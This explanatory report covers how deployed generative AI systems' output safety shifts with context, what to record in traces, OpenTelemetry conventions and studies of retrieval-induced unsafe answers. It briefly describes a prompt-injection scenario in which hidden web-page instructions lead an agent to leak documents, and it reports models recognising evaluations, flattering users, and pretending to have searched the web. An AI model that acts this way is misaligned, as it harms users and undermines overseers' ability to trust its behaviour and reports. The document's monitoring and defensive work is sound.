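# Monitoring the output safety of deployed generative AI as its context changes

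## How output safety depends on context

Generative AI systems produce text, images or code in reply to a request. Companies and public bodies run them as customer-service agents, office assistants and search tools. Most are built on a large language model, a network trained on very large amounts of text, often by a different company from the organisation running the system. Each reply depends on the model's training and on the *context* it processes before replying: standing instructions from the organisation that runs the application, the user's messages, retrieved documents, results from other programs, and notes kept from earlier conversations. A change in any of these can alter the same model's reply to the same question. An application that passed its safety tests in March may therefore give forbidden answers in June even though the model has not changed.

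*Output safety* here means compliance with the deployer's policy on what the application must not produce. The *deployer* is the organisation that runs the application and writes this policy. A hospital and a game studio will write different policies, so the same output can be safe for one and unsafe for the other. If the deployer did not develop the model, neither the deployer nor the developer sees the whole system.

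### The parts of a deployed system

An invented company assistant will serve as the running example. Employees type questions into a chat window. The assistant can search the company's document store and call two *tools*, outside programs whose results enter the context. One tool reads and opens tickets at the IT help desk, and the other fetches web pages. A request passes through the parts in this order:

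1. The application receives the message. It adds the *system prompt* (the deployer's standing instructions), the earlier turns of the conversation, any stored memory about the employee, and descriptions of the two tools.
2. An input *guardrail*, a classifier that can block live traffic, checks the message.
3. A search component looks through the *corpus*, here the document store, and places the best-matching passages in the context. Engineers call this step *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG).
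4. The application sends the assembled context to the model's *endpoint*, the network address at which the provider serves the model.
5. The model answers or calls a tool. If it calls one, the result joins the context and the model runs again, sometimes several times.
6. An output guardrail checks the answer before the employee sees it.

Different people control these parts. The deployer's engineers own the system prompt and the search settings, but any employee with the right permissions can add a file to the document store. The model provider can change what runs behind the endpoint, and the help-desk vendor can change the ticket tool. The fetched web page may come from a stranger.

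Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, sorts fifteen ways in which LLM applications fail into three groups of five, covering the model's reasoning, input and context, and the surrounding system. Several of the fifteen can occur without any fault in the model. When a long conversation outgrows the amount of text that a model can read at once, the earliest turns drop out, and the model continues without the instructions in them and without an error message. A change in a tool's data format can spoil every later step, and engineers then tend to blame the model. Vinay concludes that these are failures of systems rather than of models. The taxonomy draws on earlier literature and does not measure how common each failure is, but it explains why a deployer can learn rather little about an assistant's safety from the safety record of its model alone.

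### Monitoring and observability

*Monitoring* means measuring a system while people use it, usually to compare the results with what the deployer expects. *Observability* is how much an engineer can find out about a system's behaviour from the data it produces. The *Observability primer* in the documentation for OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for collecting such data, defines it as the ability to understand a system from outside by asking questions about it, including questions nobody foresaw. For the company assistant, monitoring might show that unsafe answers have doubled since last month, but engineers would need observability to find out why.

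The data come in three forms. A *log* is a timestamped message. A *metric* is a number aggregated over a period, such as the error rate per hour. A *trace* is the linked record of one request, made up of *spans* that each cover one step. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, under which each model call and each tool call becomes its own span. If an employee asked about a broken laptop and the assistant looked up a ticket before answering, the trace would contain at least two model calls with a tool call between them.

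Ordinary software monitoring detects slowness, crashes and errors, and an unsafe answer causes none of these. *Observability for AI Systems* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which one AI agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions and passes the text to a second agent, which then forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. All health metrics stay normal because every component works as designed. Microsoft sells monitoring products and has an interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that interest, since a server can deliver a harmful answer as quickly and reliably as a harmless one. Microsoft therefore recommends recording what context went into each run, where it came from and how far the system should trust it.

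### Why tests before release cannot replace monitoring

Tests before release can catch problems early enough to prevent harm, and they can probe rare and severe cases that a deployer would not want to wait to see in use. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" with three causes: many benchmarks do not accurately measure what they are meant to, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and no test designer can anticipate every failure. In one of its examples, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm made errors such as unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the original models, despite similar benchmark scores.

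Model outputs also vary from run to run. In its design guidance on observability, Microsoft treats an execution of such a system as a distribution over possible behaviours, so a passed test is only one sample from that distribution.

The most direct evidence on how well tests predict real use comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's test scores with rates of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations across successive GPT-5-series models. The tests used "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that had drawn bad answers from earlier models. In the 13 cases where the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests predicted the direction of the change 7 times, about what chance would give. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe answers about violent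 wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the tests but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 assistant turns in real use. Extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 turns in real use, while its rate on the tests was zero for both models.

Models can also recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to judge whether a transcript came from an evaluation or from real use. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use, although this result does not prove that it behaves better when tested.

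Williams and colleagues propose a better test. They take the opening part of recent real conversations, let the new model write the next reply, and count the unsafe replies. This method predicted the right direction of change in 12 of the same 13 cases. Realistic context appears to make a test more informative, but the method cannot replace monitoring because its forecasts hold only for traffic like the sample. The researchers list new tools and connectors, world events and seasonal habits among the things that change traffic. The largest error was a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They attribute that error mainly to differences between the test environment and the live one. Their data also exclude business accounts and traffic from other companies' applications, so the figures are only a guide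 for a system like the company assistant.

OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* (2025) describes an earlier case, in which an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The offline tests had "generally looked good", and the small group of users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it. OpenAI found that stored user memory sometimes made the flattery worse, but it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

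### What NIST means by post-deployment monitoring

The field has not yet settled on its terms. The fullest attempt to define them is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* by Rao, Keller and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system goes into at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement in that period, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and data gathering. The definition covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, but not the wider economy and society, for instance how fast businesses adopt AI.

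Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The right-hand column applies them to the company assistant.

| Category | Question | For the company assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do answers still match the documents after a search update? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | How often does the ticket tool time out? |
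| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Can employees tell which document an answer came from? |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Do fetched web pages carry planted instructions? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, rules and directives? | Do answers reveal legally protected staff data? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do employees gain or lose by relying on it? |

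Output safety spans several monitoring categories. If the assistant gives instructions for disabling a fire alarm, the cause may be a planted web page (security) or a faulty search update (functionality), and the answer may also break a regulation. NIST allows for such overlaps. Separate teams at a deployer may therefore each hold part of the evidence about one bad answer.

The categories are based on expert opinion and a literature review. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside specialists, and a larger one with 157 attendees from the NIST AI Consortium. About 200 outside experts took part in total. Staff also reviewed 87 papers, none later than June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and staff sorted excerpts from the papers into the same categories. This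 is a sound way to find out what practitioners worry about, but it cannot show which monitoring methods work. NIST presents the catalogue of difficulties as its main contribution.

Two of those difficulties bear directly on changing context. Practitioners had no agreed way to set a *baseline*, the record of how a system performed when the deployer accepted it, or to set thresholds for acting on departures from it. They also found it hard to detect *drift*, a change from that baseline over time. Attendees were also concerned that the records needed for monitoring might expose users' private information.

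### The unsafe-output rate and its four sources of change

A baseline needs a quantity. The *unsafe-output rate* is the share of outputs, in a stated population of requests, that violate the deployer's policy. Write q for a request, c for the rest of the context at the moment of the final answer, and y for that answer. The rate at time t, as the deployer measures it, is an average over requests, contexts and answers:

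R(t) = Σ Pₜ(q) · Cₜ(c | q) · Mₜ(y | q, c) · Jₜ(q, c, y)

Each factor can change separately:

- **Who asks what.** Pₜ(q) is the share of request q in the population. It moves when a new department starts to use the assistant, or when a news event prompts new questions.
- **What the context holds.** Cₜ(c | q) is the probability that context c surrounds request q. New documents, an edited system prompt or a different tool result all change it.
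- **Which model answers.** Mₜ(y | q, c) is the probability of answer y from the model behind the endpoint. If the deployer counts only what reaches employees, this factor includes the output guardrail.
- **How outputs are judged.** Jₜ equals 1 if the *safety judge*, the person or model that labels recorded outputs, marks the answer unsafe, and 0 if not. A reworded policy or a new judge changes the measured rate even when every answer stays the same.

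The separation is not perfectly clean. A new model may call tools more often, which changes the context as well as the answer.

Williams and colleagues compute an average of this kind for each type of misbehaviour, using a fixed judge. Their unit is the conversation up to the user's latest message, so the request and the earlier turns vary together. In live GPT-5.4 traffic, they counted 110.2 cases of disallowed sexual content, 63.4 of harassment and 4.6 of extremism per 100,000 assistant turns. They also tracked weekly rates for earlier models. For the median category, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than it changed between that model and the next, but the most variable categories changed more between models. OpenAI updated system prompts during those weeks, so we cannot tell how much of the variation came from users and how much from the rest of the context. Whatever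 the cause, the release of a new model version is a poor indicator of when safety changes.

An invented example shows how large the effect of context alone can be. Suppose that harmful requests to the company assistant get an unsafe answer 5% of the time when the search returns nothing of use. When it returns an answer-bearing document, one that contains what the request seeks, the figure is 40%. (Experiments on retrieval, described further on, give measured values.) At acceptance, 2% of harmful requests meet such a document:

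0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 40% = 5.7%

Then someone uploads an archive of old security audits, and the share rises to 20%:

0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 40% = 12%

The rate has more than doubled, although the employees' questions and the model have not changed. If the deployer reran its acceptance tests with the original documents, the result would still be 5.7%.

A dashboard that covers all traffic would make the cause harder to see. Let one request in a hundred be harmful, and let harmless requests never receive an unsafe answer. The rise is then from 57 to 120 unsafe answers per 100,000 requests, and any of four changes could produce it alone:

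| Source | Change that takes the reading from 57 to about 120 |
|---|---|
| Requests | Harmful requests grow from 1% to 2.1% of traffic |
| Context | Harmful requests that meet an answer-bearing document grow from 2% to 20% |
| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests without such a document grow from 5% to 11.4% |
| Judging | The judge begins to mark about one safe answer in 1,600 as unsafe |

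If the judge wrongly labels even a slightly larger share of safe answers as unsafe, the measured rate can rise noticeably, because safe answers outnumber unsafe ones by more than a thousand to one. Depending on the cause, the deployer might restrict the archive, go back to an earlier model or correct the judge, and the wrong remedy would not change the rate. To choose the right one, the deployer has to know what the search returned for each request, which model answered it and which judge labelled the result.

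## What to record about each request

The application discards the text it assembles for a request after sending it to the endpoint, so much of the context behind an answer is soon lost. If an engineer investigates a bad answer a month later by asking the same question again, the search may return different passages and the endpoint may run a different model. The deployer therefore has to save the context, or enough information to rebuild it, during the request.

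### One request to the company assistant

Suppose an employee asks the assistant how to silence the alarm on the server-room door. The assistant reads a stored note about the employee's job, searches the document store, looks up open tickets about the door and answers with steps for disabling the alarm. The deployer's policy forbids such instructions. The assistant found the steps in an old security audit that a colleague had uploaded the week before.

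A full trace of this request has an outer span for the whole run and eight inner spans: reading the note, the input guardrail, the search, a first model call, the ticket lookup, a second model call, the output guardrail, and writing a new note to memory. A user's report and the safety judge's label may follow days later. The table lists the fields for each part and a question the deployer could not answer without them.

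| Part | What to record | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | Trace and conversation identifiers, time, application version | Which requests came after a release, and which belong to one conversation? |
| System prompt | Version label, hash of the final text | Did an edit to the instructions precede the rise? |
| Memory | Identifier and text of each note read or written, and the conversation that wrote it | Which earlier conversation put this note there? |
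| Retrieval | Query, search settings; each passage's document identifier, content hash and score, and whether it entered the context | Did new text reach the model, or did the search rank old text differently? |
| Model calls | Endpoint, requested model, reported model, sampling settings, response identifier | Did a different model answer? |
| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and parameters of all tools on offer | Did a description change, even for a tool that the model never called? |
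| Tool calls | Arguments, result or error, tool version | Did the harmful text come from a tool, and what had the model asked for? |
| Guardrails | Verdict, score, threshold, action, guardrail version | Did the model draft more unsafe answers, or did the guardrail stop fewer? |
| Output | The model's draft and the text on the employee's screen | What did the employee read? |
| User report | Time, complaint, trace identifier | Which answer does the complaint concern? |
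| Judge's label | Label, judge version, policy version | Did the answers change, or only the labelling? |

A *content hash* is a short string that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and in practice any edit gives a different one. Traces need hashes because someone can rewrite a document without renaming it. If a trace recorded only the security audit's name, an engineer could not tell whether the model had read the version now in the store or an earlier one. An engineer can use the hash to detect an edit but not to recover the old text, so the deployer must also keep earlier versions of its documents for as long as it keeps the traces that refer to them.

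Search components usually split files into passages, and a new way of splitting them changes what the model receives even if the files stay the same, so the trace should hold a hash for each passage as well as for the file. Search scores help distinguish a change in the documents from a change in the search. If the same passage scored 0.41 for the same question last month and 0.82 today, the search component or its index has changed. The application may also drop some of the returned passages to save space, and an engineer who sees only the search results could blame a passage that the model never received.

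A version label has a similar weakness for the system prompt. Many applications fill a template with the date, the user's department or other details, so "version 14" can stand for many different texts. A hash of the final text identifies which one was used and takes less storage than a full copy. If the system prompt and tool definitions total 6,000 characters and the assistant handles 50,000 requests a day, full copies would take about 300 megabytes a day. A 64-character hash for each request would take about 3.2 megabytes a day, plus one stored copy of each distinct text.

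The record needs full copies of results from the web-page tool, since a page's owner can change or delete it, and of tickets that people edit. With these copies, an engineer can later *replay* the request, which means running it again with some parts of its context kept the same and others replaced.

The guardrail fields matter most when nothing seems wrong. If the model begins to draft twice as many unsafe answers and the output guardrail stops all the additional ones, employees see no difference, but the deployer has less margin for error. Only the recorded drafts and guardrail verdicts show this change. The trace should also show when a guardrail timed out and the application let the answer through unchecked.

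User reports catch some failures that classifiers miss, but they are a poor measure of how often failures happen. An employee who wanted to disable the alarm and received working instructions has no reason to report it. Reports are more useful for finding individual traces, which requires the report button to attach the trace identifier.

Deployers should record the same information for safe answers as for unsafe ones. In the earlier example, the share of harmful requests where the model's context included a document containing the answer rose from 2% to 20%. A deployer who stored only the unsafe answers could not calculate either figure.

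### The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry publishes *semantic conventions*, agreed names and meanings for the fields in a trace, so that one analysis tool can read spans from many programs. Its conventions for generative AI cover much of the table. Under these conventions, the alarm request would produce an agent span for the run, containing a retrieval span, two model spans and a tool span.

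OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require every model span to record the type of operation and the provider, and the name of the requested model where it is available. They also recommend recording the name of the model that responded, the response identifier, the server address and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies. The provider field can be wrong because many hosting companies offer other firms' models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, and the recording software may then name OpenAI as the provider. OpenTelemetry suggests using the two model names and the server address to identify the system that answered.

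A retrieval span can hold the query, the data source and a list of documents, each with at least an identifier and a relevance score. A tool span can hold the tool's name and description, the arguments and the result. If a call fails, such as a ticket lookup, the span records an error type instead of a result. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define fields on the outer span for the agent's name and version, the conversation identifier and the data source. The deployer can put its own release number in the version field.

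By August 2026 the conventions had grown. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) lists spans for memory operations, planning, whole workflows and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that AI applications use to find and call tools. The MCP conventions describe how to pass the trace identifier from the application to the tool's server. If the help-desk vendor supported them and shared its data, its server's spans could join the assistant's trace.

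Some program has to create each of these spans. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway, a relay through which a company routes its model calls. Wang concedes that a gateway alone does not record a complete trace, because searches and tool calls inside the application may never pass through it. In the running example, a gateway would record both model calls but could miss the search that found the audit. Rao and colleagues also list logging across distributed infrastructure as a challenge for monitoring.

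### Whether the conventions are stable

On December 4, Holloran (2026) reported in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that everything in OpenTelemetry's repository for the generative-AI conventions was still marked "Development", which means that names can change. OpenTelemetry (2026) created this separate repository on May 5, 2026, and Wang dates the move of the definitions to June. The repository's front page listed no releases in June, and Wang still found none when checking again on August 21. Business Tech Navigator, a trade site, presents the conventions as a release that establishes a unified framework, but the project's own pages contradict this.

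Greptime (2026), a database vendor, judged in May that the core concepts had settled, though names and structures might still change. That seems fair, but a changed name can seriously disrupt monitoring. In the April 2026 text, the field for tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) written to a provider's cache is `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens`. In Holloran's account from December, the same field is `gen_ai.usage.cache_write.input_tokens`. A dashboard that looks for the old name would show a drop to zero after an upgrade, even though nothing in the assistant had changed.

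Two recording libraries in one application can also follow different versions. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, existing libraries should keep their old version by default, with a setting to switch to the newest one. Deployers should therefore settle on one version and store it with every trace. The usual way to declare the version is a schema address, but the conventions' June front page still had "TODO" where the address should be.

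Fields with identical names can also differ in meaning. Holloran notes that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes text reused from a cache, while Anthropic's leaves it out. If 8,000 tokens of a 10,000-token context come from the cache, a program that copies each provider's number will record 10,000 for OpenAI and 2,000 for Anthropic. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, the count should include cached tokens. The difference matters for safety because a sudden fall in input tokens can mean that the application has begun to cut off instructions or earlier turns, and switching from OpenAI to Anthropic without correcting the count would produce the same pattern.

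### Fields that safety work has to add

OpenTelemetry designed its conventions for many purposes, including tracking cost and speed, and they leave out some information that safety work needs. The April 2026 text specifies fields for a document's identifier and score but not for a content hash. The model span has fields for the text of the system prompt and the tool definitions but not for their versions, and the tool span has no field for the tool's version. A retrieval span shows only what the search returned, so an engineer must compare it with the model's input messages to find out which passages entered the context.

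Neither the April text nor Wang's August list includes an operation for guardrails. Contributors have proposed fields for detected threats, including the rule, its severity and whether the system allowed or blocked the action. Until the project adopts something similar, deployers have to create their own span or use the evaluation event, which Wang describes as a standard way to attach an evaluator's result to a response. The event has fields for a score, a label and an explanation. It could also carry the safety judge's labels and user reports, but Wang mentions no field for the evaluator or policy version, and deployers need both versions to compare labels from different months.

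Details matter when recording how an AI application uses memory. In February 2026 a contributor to the project, nagkumar91 (2026), drafted software to record the operations of Mem0, a program that stores notes for AI applications. The draft records whether a note belongs to a user, an agent or a session, along with the note's identifier and, if the deployer opts in, its content. It marks an addition as a merge and an update as an overwrite. An overwrite destroys the earlier note, so the trace may hold the only copy of its text. The draft does not list the conversation the note came from, which someone investigating a planted instruction would want first.

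Deployers can add any missing field under a name they choose. Wang advises keeping these additions alongside the standard fields so that general-purpose tools still work.

### Why message content is off by default

In the default configuration, the trace of the alarm request would show a search, two model calls and a ticket lookup, along with their durations and the names of the models. It would omit the question, the system prompt, the ticket and the answer. It would also omit the list of retrieved documents, because the conventions make even their identifiers and scores optional.

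OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for leaving content out: the cost of storing it, legal requirements, and the need to give different people access to operational data and to user data. Holloran adds that companies often guard their tracing systems less strictly than their databases. In the software Holloran describes, a setting named `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT` controls whether content is recorded, and its default is `NO_CONTENT`.

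Under the conventions, a deployer can record no content, place it directly in the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry considers placing content in the spans suitable mainly for test environments, and recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive or bulky data. A separate store can have its own access rules and deletion dates. The April text did not yet define a common format for the references, so each deployer had to devise its own.

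The default records too little for safety monitoring. A deployer that records no content can count guardrail blocks but has no answers for a judge to label. The third option fits the company assistant best. The spans hold identifiers, hashes, versions and verdicts, and the text goes in a restricted store.

### Limiting what the records expose

A store of traces can be more sensitive than any of the systems that feed it, because it combines employees' questions with passages from personnel files, help-desk tickets and notes about individual people. An engineer with access to all traces can in effect read documents they don't have permission to open in the document store. The deployer should therefore restrict access to a trace's text at least as strictly as access to the most sensitive source in it, and log who reads it.

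*Redaction* removes or masks personal details before storage. OpenTelemetry provides for a hook, a program that can alter messages before they go into the spans or the separate store. But redaction can also remove evidence of a violation. If the assistant wrongly disclosed a colleague's home address and the hook masked all addresses, the stored answer would look harmless. Labelled placeholders such as "home address of person 3" preserve more meaning. For flagged requests, the deployer can also keep an encrypted original that two people must agree to open. A replay from redacted text is only approximate, because the model originally read the real names.

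An ordinary hash can reveal a short text, such as an employee's name, because anyone who guesses the text can hash the guess and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key used to compute it stays secret.

### Sampling and retention

Keeping every full trace for long is expensive and increases the privacy risk, so the deployer can instead keep all flagged requests and a random share of the rest. A request is flagged if a guardrail reacted, a user complained or the judge labelled the answer unsafe. If 300 of the assistant's 100,000 requests in a month are flagged and the deployer keeps 2% of the others, the store holds 300 + 1,994 = 2,294 traces. Flagged requests then make up 13% of the store but only 0.3% of the traffic. To estimate rates for all traffic from the store, the deployer must record with each trace the probability with which it was kept. The random share is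 essential because it may contain unsafe answers that triggered no guardrail and no user complaint.

Ordinary trace sampling won't work for this plan because samplers often decide what to keep when a span begins, before a guardrail has checked the answer. The fields that should be available at that point under OpenTelemetry's conventions are the operation, the provider, the requested model and the server's address and port. The deployer therefore has to hold finished traces for a while before choosing which to keep, which engineers call *tail sampling*. A few seconds are not enough for user reports, since an employee may complain days later. Random selection should also take whole conversations, because a later message often makes little sense without the earlier ones.

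The separate content store can hold conversations that the sampling plan excludes, because OpenTelemetry recommends running the upload hook whether or not the sampler keeps the span. This protects evidence, but a deployer who believes it stores 2% of conversations may have the text of all of them. The deletion rules need to cover both the content store and the trace store.

How long to keep traces depends on how slowly problems emerge. If a note planted in the assistant's memory takes effect after four months but the deployer deletes traces after three, the record of the conversation that planted it will be gone. The deployer might reasonably keep everything for two weeks and the text of flagged and randomly chosen conversations for six months. After that, it would keep only versions, hashes, verdicts and counts. Wang stresses that OpenTelemetry leaves retention, access and redaction to the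 operator, and advises writing a policy for them before turning on content recording.

### Learning from conversations without reading them

A deployer can answer some questions without individual traces. For example, a summary of topics is enough to show that a new department has begun to use the assistant for legal advice. Anthropic built Clio to produce such summaries and described it in December 2024. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations and checks the rest for private information before an analyst sees them. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy.

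Anthropic also used Clio to find coordinated misuse, such as a network of accounts that produced search-engine spam from similar prompts. Each conversation looked fairly ordinary on its own, and the pattern was visible only when the conversations were grouped together.

Clio protects privacy through instructions to models, minimum group sizes and audits, but these do not provide a mathematical guarantee. In 2025, researchers at Google introduced Urania, a system that provides one through *differential privacy*. It adds calibrated randomness so that including or removing any one conversation can have only a limited effect on the published summary. The summaries lose some detail as a result, especially on small topics.

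Both systems are best at showing shifts in what people ask, the first of the four sources of change in the unsafe-output rate. Neither can replace traces, because if the assistant tells one employee how to disable an alarm, that case is too small to form a group, and a topic summary would not contain the hash of the audit.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging for *high-risk* systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for. A company's assistant that answers IT questions probably wouldn't qualify, but it probably would if the company used it to rank job applicants or evaluate employees' performance.

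Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by both the provider (the Act's term for the organisation that develops a system or markets it under its own name) and the deployer. Articles 19 and 26 require both to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Data protection law can be such an exception, and it also forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than they need, so the six-month minimum does not entitle them to keep every conversation in full.

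These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products under EU safety legislation.

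For most systems, Article 12 states the purposes of logging but not which fields to record. For remote biometric identification, it requires logs to include the period of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It has no similar list for generative AI and does not mention retrieved passages, tool descriptions or guardrail versions. A deployer's logs may therefore pass an audit but lack the hash needed to trace a bad answer to a recent upload.

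## How retrieved documents change output safety

The trace of the alarm request contains a passage from the old security audit, but that doesn't prove the audit caused the unsafe answer. The model may have learned in training how to disable such an alarm, and might have explained it without the audit. To separate these possibilities, researchers have put the same harmful questions to the same models with and without retrieved documents. They disagree on whether answers stay safe if the corpus contains nothing harmful.

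### Four possible mechanisms

In the simplest case, a retrieved document contains the harmful information and the model copies or summarises it. A related document without that information might also prompt the model to recall harmful details from its training. For example, a manual on how door alarms work could lead the model to add the steps for disabling one. Retrieval may also change the task. Developers train models to refuse harmful questions mainly in short exchanges without documents, and a model told to summarise five sources may be less likely to refuse. Finally, the length of the retrieved text might weaken refusal, whatever its subject.

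These mechanisms predict different results when researchers vary the documents:

| Mechanism | Document with the answer | Related document without it | Random document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the answer | More unsafe answers | No change | No change |
| Prompts recall | More | More | No change |
| Changes the task | More | More | More |
| Adds length | More, growing with the amount of text | Same | Same |

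The deployer could screen the company assistant's document store to keep documents from supplying harmful answers, but the other mechanisms would still operate even if no harmful documents remained.

### Unsafe answers from safe documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered every question once from its own knowledge and once using only five paragraphs that a search program had picked from English Wikipedia. A third run let the models add their own knowledge to the paragraphs, and the results were nearly the same. Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labelled the answers. Retrieval markedly increased the share of unsafe answers for eight of the eleven models. Llama-3-8B's share rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and its unsafe answers covered all 16 risk categories instead of 7.

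An and colleagues then had two models check the paragraphs. For 94.7% of the questions, the models judged all five paragraphs safe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for six of the eleven models.

| Model | No documents | All five documents safe | At least one unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
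| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |

The overall rate for Llama-3-8B is the average of its two retrieval figures, weighted by how often each situation occurred:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

Retrieving an unsafe paragraph made an unsafe answer four times as likely. But such paragraphs were rare, so 82% of the model's unsafe answers came when the retrieved documents were safe.

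In a sample of these answers, An and colleagues found two patterns. In some, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as turning a document about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it added details from its own knowledge, although it had been instructed to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that a relevant document makes the topic seem acceptable to the model, which then tries to be as helpful as it can, but they leave this explanation for others to test.

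Gemma-7B was slightly safer with safe documents than with none, but part of its apparent safety came from failing to find information. In a separate test, it declined 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents. A more capable successor would lose that protection, so a low rate of unsafe responses can be misleading.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison from Wikipedia, a fairly clean source, to live web search. It tested GPT-4o-mini and four small open models (models that anyone can download) alone, as agents that could search Wikipedia, and as agents that could search the web. An evaluator model scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. On one of two sets of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini's average score fell from 4.59 alone to 4.10 with Wikipedia and about 4.0 with the web. Its refusal rate fell from 75%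 to 68% and then to about 60%. On the other set, its score fell only slightly, from 4.93 to between 4.73 and 4.78.

Yu and colleagues also tested "uncensored" versions of the open models, which other developers had altered to remove the tendency to refuse. They report that ordinary models with retrieval often behave less safely than uncensored models without it. This was true of several models on their tests of social bias. In the safety scores for harmful requests, it was true only of Mistral on one set, and the difference was less than 0.1 points, well within the margin of error.

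To find the cause, Yu and colleagues varied how much one of the models, LLaMA-3.2-3B, retrieved. A single Wikipedia document lowered its scores, and more documents and more rounds of searching lowered them only slightly further. Better search queries, which raised the share of relevant documents found from 17% to 50%, made little difference. They concluded that the decline is "largely independent of retrieved context itself" and suggested that retrieval shifts the model from judging a request to carrying it out.

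The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. It had no condition with irrelevant documents, and nobody checked which documents contained harmful answers. The figures for search quality come from a fact-checking dataset, so they don't show whether the better queries found more harmful material. The agents also had different instructions from the models alone, and an instruction to search and answer could reduce refusals by itself. Safety instructions shifted results in the other direction, bringing GPT-4o-mini's score back up to 4.46 on the set where it had dropped to about 4.0.

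### Separating the answer from the topic

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) supplied the documents directly instead of using a search program, so they knew what each model had read. They used 346 harmful questions in 20 categories, and the answer to each question was in a known Wikipedia article. Five open models answered every question four times: with no documents, with the article that held the answer, with articles on the same topic that didn't hold the answer, and with random articles on subjects such as birds and gardens. Another model checked that the articles meant to hold the answer had at least part of it and that the others on the same topic didn't.

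The table shows *accuracy*, the percentage of replies that conveyed the specific harmful content in a reference answer. Lower figures are safer.

| Model | No documents | Answer-bearing | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
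| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured harmfulness separately from accuracy, counting a reply as unsafe if at least two of three safety judges flagged it. All five models also had the highest rate of unsafe replies with documents that contained the answer, and the lowest with random documents. With on-topic documents, the rate for Gemma, Llama and Ministral was about the same as with no documents, or lower. It was slightly higher for Phi, though still very low, and clearly higher for Qwen.

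Judged harmfulness was lower than accuracy overall, partly because the judges passed some accurate replies that described historical crimes or were presented as "for educational purposes". But a reply can also be harmful without matching the reference. When Qwen was given on-topic documents instead of none, its accuracy barely changed but its harmfulness rose. In one example, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents. With on-topic articles, it said they didn't contain the information, then listed steps anyway. With random articles, it said only that they didn't contain the information.

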